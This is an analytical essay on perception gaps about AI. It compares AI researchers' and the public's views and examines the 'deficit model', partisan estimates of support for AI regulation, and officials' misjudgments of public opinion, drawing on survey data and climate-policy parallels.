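Several surveys show that AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public is, but that the two groups are about equally worried about weak regulation. There is much less evidence about what each group thinks the other believes, and no one seems to have asked either group to estimate the other's poll answers.

### More hopeful, but just as worried about weak regulation

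The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The table shows some of the results from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
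| More excited than concerned about the growing use of AI | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

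The 58% figure for the public comes from Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, while McClain and colleagues round it to "about six-in-ten". In a later chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, they add that 21% of experts and 16% of the public were unsure about regulation. So at most about a quarter of either group worried more about too much regulation. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats worried more about too little.

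The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some effects of AI. They were slightly more likely to be highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% compared with 66%) and much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%).

Pew drew its experts from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of them on policy, social science or ethics, so the 56% who worry about weak regulation may not represent engineers. The sample also had more men than women, and 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. In an evenly split sample, the share of experts expecting a positive effect would have been about 50% instead of 56%, which is still about three times the public's share.

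*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a German study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, shows a similar gap. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic experts rated scenarios from a list of 71, ranging from AI that tutors students to AI that destroys humanity. They judged how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and beneficial it would be, and how they felt about it overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

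Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as expected risks did, while risks influenced the public's judgments much more than the experts'. Both groups saw serious danger in criminal misuse and liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses. The answers date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and the public's views may have changed since.

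Researchers who are optimistic about AI's benefits can also see high risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists and 4% of the public were simply positive.

These studies all measured people's own opinions, not their guesses about the other group's. The "perception gap" in the title of the German study is a difference in how the two groups see AI, and Brauner and colleagues did not ask either group how it sees the other. A researcher might infer from the public's pessimism about AI that the public wants much stricter rules than other researchers do. That would be wrong on Pew's question, but Pew did not ask experts to guess the public's answer.

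### The deficit model

The best evidence on what AI researchers believe about the public comes from a University College London (UCL) survey. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers in AI and related fields, and analyzed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but the responses they analyzed amount to 4.3% of the people invited. More than three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The researchers assume that people interested in the survey's topics were more likely to answer.

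The survey repeated some questions from two 2023 surveys of the British public, one by the Office for National Statistics and one by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Of the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. But when asked to pick AI's negative effects from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and only 11% were in the UK, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

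The first report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concludes that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. This term from the study of science communication refers to the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute described the finding as researchers assuming that the public lacks trust because of low AI literacy.

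It is hard to say how strong this result is. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted respondents by belief in the deficit model when analyzing worries about AI, but their 2026 paper doesn't give the question's wording or the share who agreed. The wording matters because a researcher could accept that ignorance is one reason for distrust without thinking it is the main one.

In the survey, researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Similar shares in every sector agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, 5.4% of the answers concerned the public's understanding of AI, a larger share than for bias or privacy.

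Some of those answers don't fit the deficit model well, because the researchers who gave them seem to think that ignorance makes people trust AI too much. One respondent worried that people don't recognize that current AI is just a description of statistical methods. Others worried about overuse (3.3%) or uncritical use (3.0%).

Someone who says the public worries too much is combining a belief about how worried people are with a judgment about how worried they should be, so none of these results shows whether that person misjudges public opinion. Two researchers could both know Pew's finding that 51% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI and still disagree about whether that is too many.

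The deficit model holds that people distrust AI because they know too little about it. A researcher could believe this and still estimate the level of distrust perfectly, so comparing researchers' guesses with poll results can't test the model. Testing it requires finding out whether people who know more about AI trust it more and, ideally, whether teaching people about AI makes them trust it more.

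### Does knowing more about AI mean trusting it more?

Some evidence supports the researchers' view. In the UK, 56% of people who have never used AI see it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, although they can also be more concerned. Misinformation also plays a part. Communications of the ACM describes British focus groups on military AI in which participants' assumptions came mostly from inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and social media.

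The difference between users and non-users is large, but it may arise partly because people who think AI is dangerous choose not to use it. In a 2026 King's College London poll of 2,055 UK adults, almost half were limiting their use of AI, according to *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the college's student newspaper, Roar News. The article also reports that people with experience of AI were not necessarily comfortable with it.

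The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), written with the Alan Turing Institute, allows a more detailed check. The survey covered 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, with a response rate of 62%, and asked about eight specific uses of AI. The table shows four of them.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
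| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly everyone had heard of driverless cars and police facial recognition, but people thought much better of facial recognition, so familiarity with a use of AI doesn't determine how people feel about it. This is only a weak test of the deficit model, because it compares technologies instead of people, and someone can have heard of driverless cars without knowing how they work.

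Black (57%) and Asian (52%) respondents were more likely to be concerned about police facial recognition than the population as a whole (39%), and they worried more about false accusations. Their concern is a reasonable response to the technology's record. The institutes cite research that found facial recognition classifies White men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. Lower-income respondents also saw less net benefit in AI, even after controlling for other characteristics. Teaching these people how the systems work might not reassure them, and could confirm some of their fears.

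The survey gives the deficit model some support on willingness to use AI. Among people who did not want to use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help with job applications, 27% lacked basic digital skills, compared with 16% of those who had used them or were open to doing so. The pattern held for every task in the survey, but the institutes call the differences slight, and someone who can fill in an online form may still not understand AI.

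### Knowledge and support for regulation

Researchers who accept the deficit model might also expect demand for regulation to fall as people learn about AI. Pew's survey is a useful test of this because it included experts, who know far more about AI than the public does. The experts were much more optimistic, as the deficit model predicts, but they were about as likely as the public to worry about weak regulation and almost as likely to lack confidence in companies.

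Confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly seems to have varied more with where experts worked than between experts and the public. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies and 59% of the public. Experts differ from the public in income, age and much else, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge. Still, the academics' answers count against the view that AI literacy produces trust in AI companies.

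Trends don't support the deficit model either. In the UK, 72% of the public said in late 2024 that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey in 2022–23. Over roughly the same period, chatbots went from a novelty to something 40% of people had used. The two surveys had somewhat different samples, and the institutes treat the rise as only indicative. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. Familiarity could still have made individual users more trusting while news about AI made everyone less so, but it hasn't been enough to win the public over.

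Modhvadia answers the deficit model by arguing that people can understand what AI might mean for society without knowing the technical details. The UK results fit this. People who wanted reassurance asked for measures such as procedures for appealing an AI's decision (65%) and information on how it had reached a decision about them (61%). The second is a request for knowledge about a particular decision, which a general course in AI would not provide. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, an older study of 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers, instead points to cultural values such as individualism.

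On this evidence, the deficit model is partly right about enthusiasm for AI and mostly wrong about support for regulation. An experiment that taught randomly chosen participants about AI and then measured both attitudes in all participants would test the model much better than any of these comparisons.

### What the public believes about AI researchers

No one seems to have surveyed the public about what share of AI researchers worry about a catastrophe or want regulation. The closest surveys cover the public's views on the aims of AI companies and on how AI's designers treat different groups.

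In a May 2026 poll of US adults (CBS News, 2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have thought they were trying both to make these advances and to encourage the replacement of workers, so opinion was less one-sided than it appears from the first two figures.

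Pew asked the public and experts how well the people who design AI take different groups' views into account. Among the public, 42% thought designers considered men's perspectives at least somewhat well, and 27% said the same about women's. About four in ten were unsure. Among experts, the figures were 75% and 44%. No one has measured what designers actually consider, so neither group's answers can be judged right or wrong.

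If people extend their suspicion of AI companies to AI researchers in general, they probably misjudge many researchers. Most researchers in the UCL survey agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, and two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Some named the concentration of power (3.9%) or the pursuit of profit (3.2%) as their greatest worry. But CBS asked only about companies and developers, and a person can think that companies want power while knowing that university researchers object to it.

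### Which expert opinion would people learn about?

The UCL team thinks the public gets a distorted picture of AI researchers from a few prominent voices. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts headlines about extinction with the survey, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). If people believe that extinction is most AI researchers' greatest worry, they are wrong about this sample. Whether people believe this is unknown, because headlines don't show what readers conclude from them.

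The 3% also doesn't show how many researchers take existential risk seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for only one concern, so a researcher who thought extinction was a real danger but worried more about propaganda would not be counted. The figure depends on how answers were categorized, too. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and smaller shares concerned advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since an answer could fall into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment.

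Other questions give very different results. More than three quarters of Field's respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 36% of the NLP researchers found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. All three figures could be accurate because the questions differ, though the samples differ too.

This makes it hard to predict how the public would react to learning what experts think. A person who assumed that half of all AI researchers worry most about extinction might relax on hearing that 3% do, or become more alarmed on hearing the 36% figure. An experiment would have to ask people to estimate how researchers answered a particular question, then show some of them the real figure and compare their concern with that of people who had not seen it. No such experiment on AI risk seems to exist.

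The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% rated the risk higher afterwards and none rated it lower. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all rated it lower. But the audience had heard a discussion of the arguments, and people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to them. Someone could also find the arguments convincing without knowing how many AI researchers agree with them.

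## Citizens judging other citizens and the other party

When psychologists have asked ordinary people what others think of AI, they have mainly asked how much others like the technology. No published survey seems to have asked people to estimate public support for AI regulation, or asked Democrats and Republicans to estimate each other's views on AI. The evidence on those questions consists of polls of people's own opinions and studies of how people misjudge each other's views on other issues, especially climate change.

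### Underestimating how much others like AI

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the Journal of Applied Social Psychology, directly measured what people believe others think of AI. It reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. Across these studies, people consistently underestimated how positive others felt about AI. This underestimate also reduced people's own intentions to adopt AI, and the effects were medium-sized.

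Two other beliefs accounted for part of the effect. One was outcome efficacy, roughly the belief that using AI will achieve what one wants, and the other was the perceived risk of using it. Someone who wrongly thinks that other people are unenthusiastic about AI may reasonably infer that it works badly or is dangerous.

People may not always err in the same direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 18% of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July 2026 expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years. Rescaling with g = 0.5 and a default of 50% would turn a true 18% into an estimate of 32%, so Americans guessing this figure might well overestimate how optimistic others are. People may also know fairly well who around them uses AI but have little idea what those users expect it to do to the country.

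At work, managers seem to make the opposite mistake. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports that 76% of executives believe employees are enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of individual contributors (employees who don't manage others) share that view. As with AE Studio's questions about longtermism, the 76% is the share of executives who gave that answer, not their average guess of how many employees are enthusiastic. The comparison suggests that many executives are wrong about how most employees feel, but it doesn't show by how many percentage points.

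Beliefs about how AI affects other people are distinct from beliefs about other people's opinions of AI. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT's effects on themselves and on others, and used the differences to predict attitudes toward regulating it. A person might want regulation because she thinks chatbots mislead other people more than they mislead her, and she could still know exactly how many others want regulation too.

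### Liking AI and wanting rules for it

Many people who like AI also want more rules for it, so the finding that people underestimate others' enthusiasm for AI doesn't show that they misjudge support for regulation. In Navigator Research's October poll, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

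People's expectations of AI are somewhat related to their views on regulating it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers an earlier survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and bad effects and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

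So a person who overestimates how gloomy others are about AI might also overestimate how many want regulation, though probably only slightly. Suppose she wrongly places 10% of the population in the "very negative" group instead of the "equally positive and negative" group, but otherwise knows the figures above. Her estimate of the share who think the government has done too little would rise by less than 3 percentage points.

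The climate research points the other way, toward a large underestimate.

### The climate comparison

Climate policy is a useful comparison because it also concerns whether governments should act on a long-term risk. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 US adults to estimate what percentage of Americans supported four policies and what percentage worried about climate change. They compared the estimates with polls that Yale's climate communication program published the same year. The polls used the same survey company and described the policies in the same words, so wording can't explain the errors in the policy estimates.

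| Opinion | Actual share of Americans | Average estimate | Perception error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43.4% | −36.6 |
| Support for a carbon tax, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 36.6% | −30.4 |
| Support for 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 39.5% | −26.5 |
| Support for a "Green New Deal" | 66% | 37.9% | −28.1 |
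| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% | −22.7 |

(The worry item is the exception on wording, since the Yale poll asked about "global warming". Another poll from the period, which did ask about climate change, found 72% concerned, which would make the error larger.)

At least two thirds of Americans supported each policy, but the average respondent thought supporters were a minority. Depending on the policy, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. Respondents were no more accurate about their own state than about the country, and education made little difference. People with doctorates underestimated support by 27 points on average, and people who had reached 12th grade but had no diploma underestimated it by 28.

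False consensus was present but much smaller than the error both parties shared. Republicans, who are less likely to support these policies, gave estimates 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did, but Democrats' estimates were also below 50%. Respondents estimated the views of Americans in general or people in their state, so the study doesn't show what either party believes about the other.

Rescaling could produce these results if people expect a typical policy to be unpopular, but not if they rescale toward 50%, which would leave a true 66% at about 58%, still a majority. With a weight of 0.3 on what people know about the particular policy and a default of 27%, the rescaling formula comes within 2 points of all four policy estimates. This is only suggestive, because the four estimates are so similar that they are easy to fit. But Americans may underestimate support for almost any popular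 policy, and the error may have little to do with climate change.

A later study gives this idea some support. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported 20 proposals and another 1,000 to estimate support for them. None of the proposals concerned AI. Some concerned the environment, while others would require Congress to report on the long-term effects of laws or make federal judges retire at 75. Average support was about 80%, and the average estimate was about 41%. The fit to the climate policies would have predicted an average estimate of 43%.

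Law and colleagues had expected that people might judge support for these proposals more accurately than support for climate policy, since the proposals divide the parties less, but people did no better. Democrats underestimated national support by 27 to 46 points, depending on the proposal, and Republicans by 31 to 46 points. This matters for AI because it suggests that people can badly underestimate support for a policy even when most voters in both parties favor it.

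The study may overstate the problem for two reasons. Law and colleagues chose the 20 most popular proposals from a list of 50, and people who guess about 40% for everything will underestimate support most on the most popular proposals. They also used a scale with no neutral option and counted everyone who "somewhat" supported a proposal as a supporter. Respondents asked how many Americans "support" it may have pictured firmer supporters.

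People outside the United States also misjudge each other's views on climate change. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people across 11 countries underestimated how many others believe humans cause climate change.

If Americans guess about AI the way they guess about these climate policies, they will say that roughly 40% of the public wants more regulation when 66% does. They might underestimate support even more if their guesses lag behind changes in public opinion. Sparkman and colleagues mention that people tend to base their guesses on the opinions of earlier decades, and support for more AI regulation rose by 6 points between December 2025 and October 2026. On the other hand, people may have seen so much worried coverage of AI that they assume everyone wants rules. They have also heard much less organized opposition to AI regulation than to climate policy,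 which has faced decades of public argument. The 40% prediction is therefore a hypothesis, which a single survey question could test.

### How far apart the parties are

Most voters in both US parties want more regulation of AI. In the Navigator Research poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents did. The opinion gap between the parties was 13 points in that poll, and other polls have found gaps from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the question.

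For *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), Verasight asked 2,840 registered voters whether the government should regulate AI "significantly". CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, asked about a specific rule that would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI systems that make decisions. The Pew Research Center has asked about feelings, trust and national goals. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two of its surveys from 2025, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a third. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

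| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they trained decision-making AI (CISSM) | 76% | 77% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI needs significant government regulation (Verasight, April 2026) | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
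| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, March 2025) | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Being the world leader in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |

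The parties agree almost exactly on the disclosure rule and on how concerned they are. They differ most on questions that mention what the government has done, whether it can be trusted, or whether the country should come first in AI.

The wording of the Annenberg question helps explain its large gap. To say that the government has done "too little" is to criticize the government, and Republicans currently have a president of their own party. Only 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much, compared with 8% of Democrats. Where the parties differed was on whether it had done "about the right amount", which 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought. The Republican figure had been 38% in the spring, when 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said "too little". (The center's press release put independents at 72% in the spring, but its later tables put them at 61%.)

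The questions about trust also seem to measure feelings about whoever is in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Views on AI alone are unlikely to have produced this reversal.

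Accurate reports of polls could mislead voters about what each party wants on AI regulation. A voter who reads that Republicans trust the government on AI and Democrats don't could easily, but wrongly, conclude that Republicans want strict regulation and Democrats want little. A voter who reads that more Republicans want the country to lead in AI could wrongly conclude that Republicans oppose regulation. None of these polls measured whether voters draw such conclusions.

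### The missing question

In a 2016 study, political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra compared perceived and actual differences between the parties on issues other than AI. Respondents gave their own positions on several policies, then placed typical Democratic and Republican voters on the same scales. The perceived gap is the distance between the average placements of the two parties' voters.

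Levendusky and Malhotra found that people saw the public as more divided along party lines than it was. In the election surveys that Fernbach and Van Boven describe, people typically thought the divide was about twice its actual size.

The more recent *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) includes a survey of 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about how much they care about the environment when they shop. The study did not measure opinions about AI. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 5 and estimated how a typical member of the other party would rate them. Democrats underestimated Republicans' ratings by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large error. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican was moderately in favor. Republicans' estimates of Democrats' ratings were off by about a quarter of a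 standard deviation.

In an AI version, researchers could ask, "Out of every 100 Republicans, how many want more regulation of AI?" They would ask the same about Democrats, then ask for the respondent's own opinion in the same words. Percentages would work better than ratings of a "typical" party member because most voters in both parties want more regulation. A respondent who knew this would say that the typical Democrat and the typical Republican both want more, and could not report that the parties differ by 13 points.

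Respondents should estimate support in both parties, including their own, because a low guess about the other party can have two different causes. Suppose Democrats guess that 36% of Republicans want more regulation, when 61% do. If they also guess 41% for Democrats, when the correct figure is 74%, they probably just expect all policies to be unpopular. The numbers fitted to the climate study would produce these two guesses. If they instead guess 74% for Democrats, they misjudge Republicans in particular.

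Ordinary rescaling toward 50%, with g = 0.5, would lead voters to put Democrats at 63% and Republicans at 56%, a perceived gap of 7 points instead of the real 13. A perceived gap of 26 points, twice the real one, would therefore be good evidence of exaggeration. Paying some respondents for accuracy would help show whether they believed their answers. Asking about the government's record on AI, as well as about more regulation, would also be useful because the real gap is wider on the government's record and people may not know this.

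### Would voters exaggerate the difference?

People may exaggerate the partisan divide on AI partly because Republicans have a reputation for opposing business regulation, and someone who knows nothing about their views on AI may rely on it. Even specialists have reasoned this way. In the Cobb County Courier article *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, political scientists report asking Americans whether the government should strictly regulate AI. They expected a partisan divide because the parties differ on regulating business, but they found none, and 58% of respondents favored strict regulation. In the same poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The researchers were stating a hypothesis, not estimating a percentage, but a voter could reason the same way and never see the poll.

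Lees and Cikara's participants also misjudged a rival party when they knew nothing about it.

Voters might also infer what a party's ordinary members think from what its leaders say. President Trump has said that the United States must have the world's most powerful AI systems, which could lead Democrats to believe that most Republicans oppose limits on AI. In the spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. People may well exaggerate the difference between the parties' voters if they judge those voters by how they see Trump and Harris. But the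 Harris question did not ask respondents what they thought each party's voters wanted.

Answers to the same question are also some of the best evidence that party stereotypes about AI have not yet formed. The 65-point gap was the smallest on any of the eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. Levendusky called the relative lack of polarization on AI "particularly striking" and thought either party could gain by persuading voters it had the right approach. If many voters see no difference between the leaders, they may not see much difference between their supporters either.

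The parties' positions have also changed too quickly for a fixed stereotype to be very useful. Anderson and Bishop report that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI since 2021. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, but by June 2025 the difference had disappeared. A Democrat who remembers the older polls might overestimate how worried Republicans are, while one who relies on the party's pro-business reputation might underestimate it. Across many respondents, these errors could partly cancel out.

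Some voters also distinguish between politicians and the public. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that large majorities in contested states and districts believe polarization in government comes from elected officials and not from the American people. People who believe this may be less likely to judge the other party's voters by its leaders. However, people can easily think well of "the American people" in general and badly of the 40-odd percent who vote for the other party, so this is weak evidence about what voters would guess the other party's opinions to be.

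Democrats probably underestimate how many Republicans want AI regulation, because the Republican Party's reputation, its president's statements and the general tendency to underestimate support for policies all lower their guesses. Guesses about Democrats are harder to predict, because the general tendency would make them too low but a reputation for favoring regulation would raise them. The study of green shopping found much larger errors about Republicans than about Democrats. But the parties have fought over the environment for decades, so the errors about AI may be smaller.

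Partisan differences over AI may grow. In December 2025, 7% of Americans in Navigator's polling put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on; by October 2026, 21% did. Axios (2026) reports that in its annual Harris poll on company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap has widened for Nvidia and Meta too. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study by researchers who think voters are already sorting themselves into opposing camps on AI.

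Voters could notice real polarization and adjust their guesses, so it would not by itself create a perception error. On regulation, though, Republicans have recently moved toward the Democratic position. The share of Republicans who say the government has done too little rose from 53% to 58% between the two Annenberg surveys, a small change that may be partly noise. If this trend continues while the parties' attitudes toward AI companies drift apart, voters who follow the arguments about the companies could wrongly conclude that the parties are moving apart on regulation too.

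## Officials and policy staff judging the public

A legislator who wrongly believes that most voters oppose AI regulation may never propose a rule that voters would have accepted, and an aide with the same belief may leave it out of a draft. Political scientists have measured what officials believe about voters' opinions on guns, pensions, immigration and climate change. Their results suggest what a similar survey about AI might find, but they aren't evidence about AI.

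### State politicians in the United States

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and candidates in October 2014, roughly a fifth of those they invited. They asked the politicians what percentage of their district would agree with various statements. They took the statements almost word for word from a poll of 56,200 Americans, which was large enough to show average opinion in those districts. The errors in the table are rounded separately.

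| Statement | Residents who agreed | Politicians' average estimate | Perception error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Ban assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
| Grant legal status to working, taxpaying illegal immigrants with no felony record | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
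| Let employers and insurers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |
| Let police question anyone they think may be in the country illegally | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |

Politicians underestimated support for all five liberal policies and overestimated it for both conservative ones. Broockman and Skovron got much the same result when they looked only at sitting legislators, only at election winners, or only at candidates in close races. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats erred in the same direction, and false consensus can't easily explain the Democrats' errors. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician believed that opponents outnumbered supporters three to one.

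The conservative slant may be smaller than the table suggests. The liberal policies in this survey were also the more popular ones, and politicians' average estimates all fell between 37% and 50%. Someone who guessed 45% on every item would have erred in the same direction as the politicians each time.

A better test compares two policies with similar support. About 46% of residents favored legal status for immigrants and about 44% favored the birth control exemption. If politicians were only guessing too close to the middle, they should have given nearly the same estimate for both, but they guessed 37% for the liberal policy and 47% for the conservative one. Their guesses therefore do seem to slant conservative, although much of the 36-point error on background checks may come from guessing near the middle.

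On each issue, politicians from more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates of opinion there, and the relationship was strong. They had a fairly good idea of how their district compared with others but were wrong about the overall level of support.

### Politicians in four other countries

In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) tested whether this pattern was unique to the United States. In 2018 and 2019, they interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. The politicians estimated public support for specific proposals on pensions, workers' rights, immigration, and social questions such as euthanasia. The researchers asked them to count only citizens who had an opinion, and calculated actual support the same way, so the two could be compared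 directly.

On average across all the proposals, 81% of the politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. The share ranged from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada. Politicians on the left and right made similar errors. They also overestimated how conservative their own party's voters were.

Immigration was the exception, as Belgian and Swiss politicians overestimated how conservative the public was on it, while Canadian and German politicians underestimated it. The direction of the error therefore depends on the issue and the country, so we can't assume that officials underestimate support for AI regulation just because politicians elsewhere underestimated support for liberal policies. AI regulation may not even count as a liberal policy, since most voters in both US parties want more of it.

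Broockman and Skovron suggested that politicians get a distorted picture of public opinion because conservatives contact them more often. Pilet and colleagues asked citizens in the four countries they studied whether they had contacted a politician in the past year, and found no consistent difference between liberals and conservatives, except on pensions.

Some of the error may not be specific to politicians. *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens* (Fornaro, 2025) found that 1,536 US adults underestimated support for access to abortion in most of the circumstances the survey asked about. The errors were small, less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and people who called themselves "pro-life" made the largest. In the study by Sparkman and colleagues, citizens made large errors about climate policy. Researchers would have to ask officials and citizens the same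 questions at the same time to find out whether officials are worse judges.

### Unelected officials, lobbyists and congressional aides

Unelected people do much of the work on regulations. The political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira surveyed 3,743 of them between November 2020 and January 2021, including civil servants, lobbyists, journalists and think tank staff. According to Society Today's *Do Elites Know What We Want?*, respondents estimated what percentage of the public supported policies such as a carbon tax, a wealth tax and a path to citizenship for immigrants. Compared with a poll of 1,098 likely voters, their estimates were off by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

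These errors followed the respondents' own opinions and had no general conservative slant. Republicans underestimated support for a wealth tax, for example, and Democrats overestimated support for a path to citizenship. According to *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024), people who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about 10 points, and people who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about the same amount.

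The two sides' estimates were about 20 points apart. Dawes's argument can't justify a difference that large for lobbyists and civil servants, because they can look up polls.

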